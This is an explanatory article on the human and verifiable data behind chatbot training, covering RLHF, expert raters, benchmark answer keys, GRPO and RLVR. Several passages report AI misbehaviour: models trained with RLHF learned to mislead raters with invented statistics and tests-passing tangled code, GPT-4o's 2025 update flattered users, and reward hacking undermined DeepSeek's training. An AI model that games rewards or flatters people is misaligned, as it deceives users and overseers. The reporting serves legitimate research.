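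Two studies from November 2026 suggest that ratings are less to blame for sycophancy than earlier work implied. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) tested three families of open models after each stage of training. Sycophancy was largely present after pretraining and training on demonstrations, and training on preferences often added little or nothing. The four most sycophantic datasets all consisted of demonstrations. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) re-examined three sets of human comparisons, including the one Sharma and colleagues had used. The preferred replies were somewhat more validating on average, but the largest differences often came where agreeing with the user was appropriate. Sharma and colleagues had also found sycophancy in Claude 2 before reinforcement learning began, but they noted that the reward model failed to train it out, as one that strongly discouraged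 sycophancy should have done.

### Mistakes that raters could not find

RLHF can make a chatbot more persuasive without making it more accurate. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) showed this on two tasks with known answers. In one, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people hired through Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide whether the choice was right. In the other, the model wrote a program, and ten students experienced in Python had ten minutes to judge it. They could run the code and write their own tests.

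The researchers trained the reading model against two reward models, one built from judgements of similar arguments and one from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare replies from two chatbots. They had too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests. They chose this reward because students in a pilot had relied on a few simple tests of their own.

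RLHF barely changed how often the models were right, but people accepted many more of the wrong answers:

| Training reward | Wrong answers accepted before RLHF | Wrong answers accepted after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

In the first of these experiments, people misjudged 58.5% of the trained model's answers, which is worse than tossing a coin. The students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests, so the errors weren't due to carelessness. The reading model had become better at inventing statistics and keeping its arguments consistent. The programming model wrote tangled code that was hard to read but passed the kinds of tests people tended to write.

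When Wen and colleagues rewarded the models for being correct, accuracy improved and the wrong answers misled people far less often, so the imperfect reward was likely the cause. The models were small (about 7 billion weights each) and the time limits were tight, so the exact percentages may not apply to commercial chatbots and professional raters.

Raters can miss errors even when they have experience and ample time. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, paid contractors from the pool that trained ChatGPT to review code into which other contractors had inserted bugs. The reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python, typically spent about 50 minutes on a review, and could run the code and consult manuals. They still caught substantially fewer of the bugs than ChatGPT did. CriticGPT, a model that OpenAI had trained to criticise code,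 caught more than either. The researchers attributed the reviewers' lower catch rate mainly to their shorter critiques, then to gaps in their knowledge of particular software libraries, and then to the difficulty of the bugs.

CriticGPT also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that raters had marked "flawless", mostly in tasks that had nothing to do with code. It sometimes reported bugs that didn't exist, but contractors who worked with it caught about as many bugs as it did alone, with fewer false alarms. McAleese and colleagues thought some people could surely outperform the models, but their reviewers were representative of the experienced contractors OpenAI was using.

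Industry complaints fit these findings. A magazine extract in beSpacific's *Laid-off lawyers, history PhDs, scientists now part of a miserable gig economy* describes chatbots trained on graded replies as "very good at sounding smart but still too unreliable to be useful". According to *Feeding the machine*, when specialists did the judging, the results often just sounded more expert.

By 2023 some workers were also using chatbots to do their tasks, as one Kenyan annotator did with his ratings. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, posted a summarising task on Amazon's crowdsourcing site, Mechanical Turk. They used workers' keystrokes and a program that detects machine-written text to estimate that 33 to 46% had used a language model. The task involved writing, which a chatbot makes much quicker, so the share among raters could be quite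 different.

If many raters use the same chatbot, they will make the same mistakes and agree more often. A developer who relied on the agreement rate would conclude that the ratings had become less noisy, even though the raters were repeating one chatbot's judgments.

### Training too hard on a flawed score

A reward model can be accurate enough to improve a chatbot at first and then make it worse as training continues. Researchers call this over-optimisation. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* without paying for large numbers of human ratings. They used a large reward model in place of human raters to label 100,000 pairs of replies, and trained smaller reward models on most of those labels. Then they trained chatbots to score well with the smaller models. The smaller models' scores kept rising, while the large model's score, which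 stood in for human preferences, rose and then fell.

They found that simple formulas fitted the true score well. The simpler case is best-of-*n* sampling, in which the chatbot writes *n* replies and the reward model picks one:

true score = *d* × (α − β*d*)

For reinforcement learning, the formula is

true score = *d* × (α − β ln *d*)

Here *d* measures how far the selected or trained replies have moved from what the original chatbot would write. It is the square root of the KL divergence, which is the average of the logarithm used in the KL penalty. The constant α reflects how quickly the replies improve at first, and β how quickly the reward model's errors reduce that improvement. With illustrative values of 1 for α and 0.2 for β, best-of-*n* sampling reaches its highest true score, 1.25, when the reward model picks from about 1,400 replies. Picking from 60,000 lowers the true score to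 1.16.

Ordinary random error cannot explain why the true score fell. If the reward model's score equals the true score plus independent noise, and the true score and the noise both follow bell curves, then choosing high-scoring replies selects partly for quality and partly for noise. The true score therefore rises more slowly than the measured one, but it never falls. For it to fall, the reward model's errors must have some other pattern, such as growing larger among the unusual replies that training favours. In this experiment, the errors came from what the smaller models had failed to learn rather than from the raters, because the large model always labelled its preferred reply as the better one.

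Larger reward models and more comparisons both helped. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models performed barely better than chance, and training on the same data four times instead of once made no difference to the true score. The KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early. Gao and colleagues could not find a simple rule for how the benefit grows with the number of comparisons, a gap that *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out.

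Real human ratings produce a similar effect. Bai and colleagues split their comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, and trained a chatbot against one of them. The two reward models gave the chatbot similar scores for about the first 150,000 training samples. After that, the one used in training gave higher scores than the other. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same rise and fall in methods that train a chatbot directly on comparisons, without a reward model, and correcting for length did not prevent it.

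A developer can catch this kind of decline by collecting fresh ratings, because people like an over-trained model's replies less. But fresh ratings won't help if the new raters have the same bias that training exploited. In the experiments by Wen and colleagues, for example, human approval went up while accuracy stayed about the same.

OpenAI had a similar experience with ChatGPT, which hundreds of millions of people used. On 25 April 2025 it updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's standard model, and three days later it began to withdraw the update. The new version flattered users, reinforced their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. The following week, OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that, among other changes, it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which weakened the main reward signal that had limited sycophancy.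 The update had done well in OpenAI's routine evaluations, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway.

The company changed several things at once and did not publish a measurement of how much each contributed. The clicks also came from ordinary users reacting to replies to their own messages, not from paid raters with instructions. The episode is therefore better evidence about the risks of training on approval than about the quality of crowd work.

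### When disagreement is a matter of taste

Two raters can disagree without either being wrong, as when they prefer different stories. If 60% of people like short replies and 40% like detailed ones, two people chosen at random will agree only 52% of the time. Someone applying the formula for random error would conclude that they were choosing almost at random. More ratings would measure the split precisely, but training with a single reward model would still push the chatbot towards short replies for everyone.

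Several results suggest that personal taste was a minor factor in the early projects. OpenAI divided its InstructGPT contractors into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted the choices of the contractors they were trained on 72.4% of the time, and those of the group left out 69.6% of the time. So most of what the models learned applied to the whole team, although the team was small and OpenAI had selected its members with the same test. In the summarisation project, researchers who discussed their comparisons agreed about 95% of the time. Some may have deferred to a colleague, but many of the initial disagreements were probably oversights or different readings of the instructions.

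Hosking and colleagues also found that raters agreed least on whether an answer contained factual errors and most on whether the chatbot had refused to answer. This suggests that raters differ in how much they know and how carefully they check, because if taste were the main cause of disagreement, facts should have been one of the easier things to agree on.

For tone and style, a developer wants to know what people prefer, and the most direct way to find out is to ask them. There is no answer key for whether a message of condolence sounds sincere. Even the preference for longer answers may be partly genuine, since longer answers can contain more information. Bai and colleagues expected human feedback to be most useful where people have intuitions that are easy to elicit but hard to turn into rules. They did not think honesty was such a case, and wrote in April 2022, seven months before the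 release of ChatGPT, that other techniques might train models to be truthful more effectively than human feedback alone.

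## Data from credentialed experts

A general rater comparing a chatbot's two well-written answers to a legal question may not notice that one cites an invented case. AI companies therefore hired people with the expertise to catch such errors. *Feeding the machine* notes that judging medical advice requires medical training. Suppliers told the reporters that software engineering was the field most in demand, followed by finance and consulting, and one had received a request for woodworking expertise.

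The experts also produced a wider range of data. A doctor can still compare answers, and Contrary Research gives the example of ranking a model's competing diagnoses. The doctor can also write a hard problem with its solution, or write out step-by-step reasoning for the model to imitate. When an expert corrects a model's answer, the developer can use the corrected version as a demonstration and pair it with the original as a comparison, because the correction should be better. Some experts are paid to search for questions the current model gets wrong, because in reinforcement learning the model learns nothing from a problem it always solves.

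### From recruitment to delivery

Suppliers keep most of their procedures private, so the example below is hypothetical. It combines the recruitment process that Contrary Research describes at Mercor with checks from two public question sets, GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam.

An emergency physician who applies to Mercor has a 20-minute video interview with an AI agent, which has reviewed her résumé and asks follow-up questions. She can retake the interview up to three times, and a pass counts towards other suitable projects. After Mercor selects her, she must verify her identity, go through a background check, and sign agreements on confidentiality and the ownership of her work before she can start logging hours.

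Her first question is about an adult pulled from a frozen lake in cardiac arrest, with a core temperature of 28°C. At what core temperature should the team first give adrenaline? She answers 30°C and writes an explanation. She then tries the question on the model. The model's answer, to give the drug immediately, is wrong, so the question goes forward. If the model had reached the right answer through faulty reasoning, she could have changed the details and tried again, as Humanity's Last Exam encouraged contributors to do.

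A second physician answers the question without seeing the key. He trained in the United States, where guidelines have allowed standard doses during rewarming, and he gives the same answer as the model. The reviewer sends the question back because it doesn't name the guidelines it relies on. The writer adds "under the 2021 European guidelines" and tests the model again. If the model answers correctly, the original question was ambiguous rather than difficult, and she has to start over. If it still fails, and another physician who hasn't seen the key agrees with it, the reviewer approves the question. The supplier then delivers the question, the key and the explanation to the developer.

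### The gap between experts and skilled non-experts

GPQA, which David Rein and colleagues published in 2023, shows how far skilled non-experts fall short of specialists, even with a search engine. Experts in biology, physics and chemistry wrote its 448 four-option multiple-choice questions. Other experts in the same field then tried to answer them, as did the non-experts, who held PhDs in other sciences according to *USA* (2026). The non-experts could use the web freely and spent over 30 minutes on average, but they answered only 34% correctly, compared with 65% for the experts, according to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026). The experts' figure rises to 74% after discounting clear mistakes they recognised afterwards, according to the benchmark catalogue LabIndex.

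Guessing alone would score 25%, so the raw scores understate the gap. Suppose that each person knows a share *k* of the answers and guesses the rest at random. The expected score is then

score = *k* + (1 − *k*)/4

A score of 34% implies that the non-experts knew about 12% of the answers, while 65% implies that the experts knew about 53%.

The same assumption gives a rough value for an expert's rating. If raters choose between a right answer and a wrong one, know the right one with probability *k*, and otherwise toss a coin, their chance of choosing correctly is *q* = *k* + (1 − *k*)/2. Then 2*q* − 1 equals *k*, and the number of ratings needed to detect a small improvement, which grows as 1/(2*q* − 1)², grows as 1/*k*². Non-experts would need about 70 times as many ratings as raters who made no errors, and experts about 3.5 times as many, so one expert rating would be worth about 20 from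 non-experts. Experts could therefore cost less overall even if they charged several times as much per hour.

GPQA uses questions designed to be hard to answer by searching the web, so the experts' advantage is probably much smaller on everyday requests. The experts also missed about a third of the questions in their own field, a good reason not to assume one expert's answer is correct.

Models have since outscored the experts. Most developers report scores on GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions whose answers the experts supported and most non-experts got wrong. GPT-4 scored 39% when the benchmark came out, and LabIndex puts the experts' accuracy on Diamond at 81.3%. Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* (2026) lists a top score of 95.45%, for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, as of September 2026. Vals AI has stopped running the test on new models because scores are no longer informative. LabIndex also cites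 an Epoch AI estimate that about 8% of the questions may be invalid.

Finding the invalid questions takes more experts. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) used patterns in many models' answers to look for wrong answer keys. It flagged 6 of the 165 Diamond questions it analysed, typically because weaker models answered almost at random while stronger ones chose the same option, which the key marks as wrong. The key could be mistaken, or the stronger models could have chosen a convincing wrong option, and a non-specialist can't reliably tell which.

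### Humanity's Last Exam and its answer key

The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and Scale AI set out to build a harder test by paying for questions that the best models failed. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes contributions from nearly 1,000 people, mostly professors, researchers and holders of graduate degrees. The best 50 questions won $5,000 each and the next 500 won $500 each. Anyone whose question was accepted could also become a co-author.

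To pass, a short-answer question had to be one that every model tested got wrong, while a multiple-choice question could be answered correctly by one model, to allow for a lucky guess. Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed. Reviewers with graduate degrees then helped refine and select the questions, and the final public exam has 2,500. At launch, GPT-4o scored 2.7% and OpenAI's o1 scored 8.0%.

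Reviewers spent an estimated three to five minutes on each question and didn't have to verify a solution if that would take more than five minutes. FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for scientific research, later used one of its agents and outside specialists to check the 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that published research directly contradicted about 30% of the answers and supported about 50%, while the rest depended on interpretation.

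The organisers arrived at lower figures after having several experts review each sampled question and letting its writer respond to objections. Phan and colleagues estimate that experts disagree with 15.4% of the public exam's answers, and with about 18% in biology, chemistry and health. The 18% rises to 25% if one objection is enough to flag a question. Much of the dispute with FutureHouse may therefore be about how much disagreement is needed to call an answer wrong.

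Phan and colleagues also point out that some answers come from the contributors' own laboratory experience, which reviewers can't look up. This is a problem for anyone buying expert data, because the unwritten knowledge that a developer can't get from the internet is also the hardest kind to check.

Later reviews found many errors in other subjects. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) closely examined 99 physics questions and found 16 whose official answers were wrong or physically impossible. Other questions had more than one defensible answer. One on metal fatigue assumed a limit of 10 million cycles, although 1 million is equally standard.

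In *HLE-Verified*, a review for Alibaba, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked every question on the exam. They accepted 668 questions as released, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Eight models scored 7 to 10 percentage points higher on average on the new version, and 30 to 40 points higher on questions whose wording or answer had been wrong. Alibaba develops models and used models' answers as one of its checks, which could have biased some revisions towards answers models tend to give. But human experts made the final decisions.

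Paying experts for questions that models fail makes wrong answer keys more common. A model that solves a problem correctly will still fail it if the official answer is wrong, so nearly all questions with wrong keys get through the filter. If 3% of the 70,000 attempts, or 2,100, had a wrong key and the models failed them all, they would make up 16% of the 13,000 questions sent to reviewers. The real figures are unknown, and the attempts may include several versions of the same question. But any supplier that pays experts to find failures has the same problem, and in training, a wrong key rewards the model for giving the wrong answer.

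Phan and colleagues thought it plausible that models would pass 50% by the end of 2025. *Watson & Holmes* (February 2026) reports a top score of about 38% on the public leaderboard, and *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (July 2026) reports scores of roughly 20 to 40% for frontier models. Stronger models have come out since, so the current best is probably higher. If about 15% of the answer keys are wrong, a perfect solver would score only about 85%.

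### What specialists' preferences teach a reward model

Companies rarely release the comparisons they buy from specialists, but NVIDIA did. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) contains 40,476 comparisons of replies from 17 models. Scale AI supplied general raters, science specialists with a relevant degree, and programmers with work experience. A second company, Translated, supplied fluent speakers of 13 other languages. Three to five people judged each pair and briefly explained their choices.

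Specialists agreed with one another about as much as general raters did. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, general raters scored 0.896, science specialists 0.894 and programmers 0.897. NVIDIA had already removed outlying ratings and the pairs with large remaining disagreements, so these figures can't be compared with the agreement rates from the InstructGPT and Anthropic projects.

In NVIDIA's experiment, Wang and colleagues trained separate reward models on ratings from specialists and from general raters. This is close to the best test of expertise, but the groups judged different prompts, and ideally they would judge the same pairs. The researchers then tested the models on RM-Bench and JudgeBench, two collections of pairs in which one reply is known to be better. The column headed "worse reply looks better" covers the RM-Bench pairs in which the worse reply was longer or more elaborately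 formatted.

| Source of ratings | Comparisons collected | RM-Bench | RM-Bench, worse reply looks better | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General raters | 18,638 | 77.1% | 67.5% | 69.7% |
| Science specialists | 4,918 | 78.4% | 70.1% | 68.9% |
| Programmers | 8,857 | 73.5% | 52.2% | 72.0% |
| All three | 32,413 | 79.9% | 71.1% | 73.7% |

The reward model trained on the science specialists' ratings was about as good as the one trained on the general ratings, though it used roughly a quarter as many comparisons. The specialists' expertise may be the reason, but their prompts were also different, and the last 10,000 general ratings may have added little.

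The reward model trained on the programmers' ratings did surprisingly badly on code. It picked the better program in only 54.8% of JudgeBench's coding pairs, compared with 59.5% for the model trained on general ratings. Wang and colleagues suggest this is because they had told programmers to consider comments and coding style as well as correctness, while the benchmark counts only whether the code works. On RM-Bench, the same reward model was right 94% of the time when the better reply also looked better, but only slightly more than half the time when the worse reply looked better.

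Combining the three groups worked best. NVIDIA used the combined reward model to train Llama 3.3, a Meta model with 70 billion weights, and raised its score on Arena Hard, a test of difficult user requests, from 62.4 to 87.0. Training with NVIDIA's previous reward model raised the score to 80.7. The data behind the combined reward model was more varied than the company's previous set and about three and a half times as large, so the improvement can't be attributed to specialists alone. The raters also skipped requests for medical, legal and financial advice, so the results don't cover some of the best-known expert work.

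Wang and colleagues take OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI's continued hiring of specialists as a sign that expert data remained valuable. The hiring shows that these companies expected the data to be worth the money, but it is weaker evidence of the data's value than a controlled comparison would be.

### What a credential does not guarantee

A degree or job title only roughly predicts how well someone will do a particular task. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark on maintaining industrial equipment, tested nine people on 40 specialist questions. The highest score, 67.5%, went to someone who reported only basic familiarity with the field, while someone with work experience scored lowest, at 25%. Nine people are far too few to show that experience is useless, but the result is a reason to test candidates rather than rely on their résumés.

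Similarly, an interview may show that a physician can discuss cardiac arrest, but not how carefully she will check the twentieth question of the day. Blind solving catches more careless mistakes, as long as the second expert is careful too.

Contractors can also pass off a chatbot's work as their own. NVIDIA's instructions prohibited copying AI-generated text, and both suppliers took steps to stop raters using language models. Credentialed experts may use chatbots this way less often than Mechanical Turk workers, but those paid per item have the same reason to save time. Requiring questions that a particular model gets wrong offers some protection, because the writer can't get the right answer from that model. But the writer can still use a better model, and the developer then pays expert rates for a competitor's output.

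Even a careful expert can reward the wrong thing when asked only for an overall preference. Suppose a lawyer prefers the better argued of two memos but doesn't look up all twelve cases it cites. Training then favours everything about that memo, including any case the model made up. This helps explain why, as *Feeding the machine* reports, models could do very well on bar exams and still invent case law. Developers who wanted experts to check each point separately had to ask for rubrics instead.

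### Pay, lawsuits and work that runs out

Expert work pays much better than ordinary rating. Mercor's contractors earned an average of $85 an hour in October 2025, and some specialists made up to $200, according to Contrary Research. Remotasks generally paid Americans $10 to $25 an hour in 2023. In early 2024, Mercor reportedly charged customers about 35% on top of what it paid contractors. At that markup, an hour of work paid at $85 would cost the customer about $115.

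High hourly rates don't guarantee a steady income. One screenwriter was hired and fired on seven projects. According to Longreads' summary of Dzieza's 2026 interviews with dozens of professionals, the work is precarious and often badly paid. Some did well, including a playwright who made $10,000 a month. A chemist found jobs demonstrating poker and singing.

Pay has also led to disputes. The software engineers whom Mercor recruited for Scale AI in 2024 complained of missing pay, which helped persuade Mercor's founder to sell to AI companies directly. By late 2025, Scale faced a lawsuit in California alleging wage theft, among other things, and Surge faced one there alleging unpaid wages and misclassification (treating people as independent contractors when the law considers them employees). Employees in California are generally entitled to a minimum wage and overtime, unlike contractors.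 The distinction matters especially in this business because people may spend hours on interviews, training and instructions before they can bill for anything.

Finding a model's mistakes also gets harder for paid experts as the model improves. GPT-4 failed 61% of GPQA Diamond, so an expert writing questions of that difficulty would have needed fewer than two, on average, to find a failure. Against a model that scores 95%, the same expert would need about 20. Dzieza writes that contractors have to satisfy each platform's opaque productivity measures, and that any one job lasts only until machines can imitate the skill. To keep finding mistakes, a physician has to write harder questions or find a part of medicine where the model is weaker.

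## Training against answers that can be checked

The physician's question about a patient at 28°C has a short answer, 30°C, so a program can check whether a model got it right. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a model on problems like this, using the result of the program's check on each attempt as the reward. *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls RLVR the dominant way to post-train reasoning models, which write out their working at length before they answer.

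### How GRPO scores a group of attempts

The usual algorithm is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024). It grades on a curve, because a right answer to a problem the model nearly always fails deserves more reinforcement than a right answer to an easy one. PPO, the algorithm behind InstructGPT, makes this adjustment with an extra network, typically about as large as the chatbot itself, that learns to predict the score an answer will receive. GRPO does without that network and compares attempts at the same problem with one another:

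advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose a model attempts a problem eight times and succeeds twice, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. The successes are 0.75 above the mean and the failures are 0.25 below it. Dividing these differences by the standard deviation gives each success an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure an advantage of about −0.58. Training then makes every token in the two correct attempts more likely and every token in the other six less likely, in proportion to these advantages.

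| Correct attempts out of 8 | Mean reward | Advantage of each success | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.125 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.25 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.5 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.875 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 0 or 8 | 0 or 1 | No signal | No signal |

*Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) uses a variant of GRPO that discards groups in which every attempt has the same reward, like those in the last row. GRPO also uses clipping to limit how much it changes the model at once. After a token's probability has moved by more than a set amount, such as 20%, the algorithm stops pushing it further in that direction.

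When a program checks only the final answer, every token in a correct attempt gets the same credit, including tokens in mistaken steps that the model later corrected. A solution with nine good steps and an error at the end gets the same penalty as one that is wrong throughout.

### From labelled steps to checked answers

In 2023, before GRPO existed, OpenAI paid people to give more precise feedback. For *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju et al., 2023), workers labeled each step in a model's solutions to competition mathematics problems as positive, negative or neutral. If a solution began with x/(3x − 7) = 2/5, a worker would accept 5x = 2(3x − 7) as the next line but reject 5x = 6x − 7, because the 7 should be 14. For most of the project, workers stopped labeling a solution at the first mistake.

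To qualify, workers had to agree with the researchers' labels at least 75% of the time on 30 test questions. They produced about 800,000 usable labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. Most of those solutions had a wrong final answer but a high score from the current reward model, so they almost certainly contained a mistake the reward model had missed. In a smaller experiment, where a large reward model did the labeling instead of workers, choosing solutions this way made the labels about 2.6 times as efficient.

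OpenAI used the reward model trained on these labels to pick the best of many solutions to each problem. Its picks were correct for 78.2% of 500 held-out problems. On recent science and mathematics exams, its picks were correct 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for a reward model trained only on final answers. The two reward models were trained on different sets of solutions, but step labels also did better in a smaller experiment that used the same solutions for both.

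The step labels were expensive, while the labels for final answers cost almost nothing because every problem came with an answer key. *DeepSeekMath* puts the share of wrong step labels in OpenAI's dataset at about 20%. Lightman and colleagues used their reward model only to choose among finished solutions, not to train the model that wrote them. In early 2024, DeepSeek trained a step scorer without human labels, tried it in reinforcement learning, and found that step scores worked better than scores for the final answer alone. *LeanPRM* (2026) gets step labels from Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check.

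In September 2024, OpenAI announced o1, a model trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), o1 solved 74% of the problems on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics exam for strong American high school students, while GPT-4o solved 12%. Taking the most common of 64 answers raised o1's score to 83%. Accuracy kept improving as OpenAI used more computing power for reinforcement learning, and as it let the model think for longer. The announcement doesn't describe the rewards or the training problems, so the common view that o1 learned mainly from checked answers is an inference.

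Two months later, *Tulu 3* (Lambert and colleagues, 2024) named the method and published the data, code and instructions for it. *Tulu 3* trained its models on demonstrations, then on preferences, and finally on problems with verifiable rewards. This last stage was added to the existing process, which still used the earlier kinds of human data.

### DeepSeek-R1-Zero and DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek went further in January 2025. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes two models, the first of which, R1-Zero, was trained without any demonstrations. The researchers started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a pretrained model, and prompted it to write its reasoning and its answer between separate markers. A program rewarded correct answers and use of the markers. The model made 16 attempts at each question, and each of the 10,400 training steps covered 32 questions, for a total of about 5.3 million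 attempts.

R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, well above the average for the students who took it. Its answers also grew much longer, and words like "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as common. DeepSeek estimated that the computing cost $202,000, excluding pretraining and assuming a rental price of $2 per chip per hour.

Guo and colleagues conclude that the key to better reasoning is "hard reasoning questions, a reliable verifier, and sufficient computational resources" rather than large-scale human annotation. But R1-Zero started from a strong base model, already trained on a great deal of mathematics and code, including some web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models. When DeepSeek tried the same training on two smaller models, neither improved meaningfully on the AIME.

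R1-Zero also mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning and was weak at writing and general questions. DeepSeek therefore began training R1, the released model, on a few thousand prepared examples. People rewrote some of R1-Zero's reasoning in a more natural style, a language model rewrote more of it using their versions as a guide, and people checked the results. After a round of reinforcement learning, DeepSeek trained the model on about 600,000 reasoning examples, mostly its own correct attempts, and about 200,000 examples of other tasks, such as writing and translation.

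A final round of reinforcement learning combined checked answers with reward models for helpfulness and safety. The helpfulness model learned from 66,000 pairs of replies, like the comparisons behind InstructGPT, except that DeepSeek-V3 rather than people judged them. It judged each pair four times, with the replies in random order, and DeepSeek kept only the pairs with a clear winner. The company used these preference rewards for only the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because longer training led to reward hacking. In one run, the helpfulness score rose while performance on programming problems fell.

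| Test | R1-Zero | R1 before the final round | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 77.9% | 78.1% | 79.8% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 75.8% | 71.2% | 71.5% |
| IFEval (following exact instructions) | 46.6% | 78.1% | 83.3% |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (general requests) | 24.7% | 62.1% | 87.6% |

Checked answers had produced nearly all of the gain in mathematics by the time R1-Zero was finished. The demonstrations and preference data mostly improved how the model handled ordinary requests. The large rise on AlpacaEval may overstate that improvement, because an AI judge scores the test and another AI judge chose the preferences used in training. The result therefore partly reflects agreement between the two judges.

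DeepSeek decided against step-level scoring, although it had worked in the company's experiments a year earlier. Guo and colleagues found it hard to define a step in general reasoning and to tell whether an intermediate step was correct. Automatic labels could be poor, and human labeling would not scale. They also expected a learned step scorer to lead to reward hacking, and retraining it would have taken more computing power. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) similarly objects that a learned step scorer is as opaque and as easy to game as the reward models replaced by answer checks. Step scores were still useful for choosing among finished answers, but DeepSeek judged that they added too little in training to justify the extra computation.

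### What an answer key does to the value of human data

A preference rating compares two particular replies, so Meta had to collect new ratings each time its Llama 2 chatbot improved. The right answer to the physician's question is 30°C no matter which model attempts it or how it reasons, so a developer can keep using the same answer key for new models until the problem becomes too easy.

A reward model can also score millions of attempts, but it is reliable only while the chatbot stays close to its starting point, so OpenAI penalised InstructGPT for drifting. DeepSeek could let R1-Zero drift much further. It kept the penalty small and reset the starting point to the latest version of the model every 400 steps.

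People still had to write the problems, but many of those used to train R1 had been written years earlier for other purposes. DeepSeek's reinforcement learning data included 26,000 mathematics problems from exams and competitions, 17,000 programming competition problems, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic problems, some of them generated by software. Two programming competition websites kept their tests private, so DeepSeek used a language model to write new ones for their problems. It kept the tests that correct programs passed and that exposed errors in incorrect programs. A laboratory could therefore start training on mathematics and code with material that teachers, competition organisers and contestants had already produced, and commission experts when that ran out.

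A wrong answer in a key penalises every correct attempt by every model trained on it, while a careless preference rating is one error among thousands. The error rates in Humanity's Last Exam are therefore more worrying for training than similar rates would be in a batch of ratings.

A correct answer key can also reward bad reasoning. If a model guesses eight times at a question with four options, it will be right twice on average. When exactly two attempts are right, GRPO gives each of them an advantage of +1.73. Across many questions, these rewards are mostly noise, because no line of bad reasoning consistently leads to the right answer. Questions with numerical answers are harder to guess, so they are more useful for training even when they test the same knowledge.

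### New ability or better odds

RLVR might teach a model to solve problems that were previously beyond it, or it might only make the model more likely to find solutions that it already found occasionally. Researchers try to tell these apart with pass@*k*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, then

pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

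Before training, a model might solve each of two test problems 5% of the time. After training, it might solve one 90% of the time and never solve the other. Its average score with one attempt per problem would rise from 5% to 45%. With 128 attempts at each problem, however, the original model would almost certainly solve both, while the trained model would solve only one.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found this pattern in open models with up to 32 billion weights. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models (the same models before RLVR) overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set of mathematics problems, the largest base model solved about 9% more problems than its trained version at 128 attempts.

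Some of the base models' successes could have been lucky guesses, so the researchers read the reasoning behind them. One base model had used valid reasoning at least once on 24 of the 25 hardest grade-school problems it solved. The base models also overtook the trained ones on programming problems, where guessing a program that passes every test is nearly impossible. A year earlier, *DeepSeekMath* had similarly reported that reinforcement learning made the model's most common answer more accurate but did not raise the chance that at least one of its answers was right.

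Yue and colleagues conclude that current RLVR makes a model more efficient at finding solutions it could already produce, and sometimes narrows the range of problems it can solve. In their experiments, training on a stronger model's solutions did add new ways of reasoning. DeepSeek's results are consistent with this: a 32-billion-weight model trained to imitate R1's answers scored 72.6% on the AIME, while the same base model trained with large-scale reinforcement learning scored 47.0%.

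A likely cause is that RLVR can reinforce only what a model produces. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) notes that the problems most in need of new reasoning also give no signal, and argues that training on a suitable sequence of problems can overcome this.

But Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) at NVIDIA report in *ProRL* that prolonged reinforcement learning found strategies "inaccessible to base models, even under extensive sampling". If so, the limit that Yue and colleagues found may come from short training runs rather than from RLVR itself. NVIDIA's *Breaking Through Reinforcement Learning Training Limits with Scaling Rollouts in BroRL* reports, however, that after thousands of steps the gains shrank, and the model eventually stopped improving or got worse. The company then tried having the model make more attempts at each problem.

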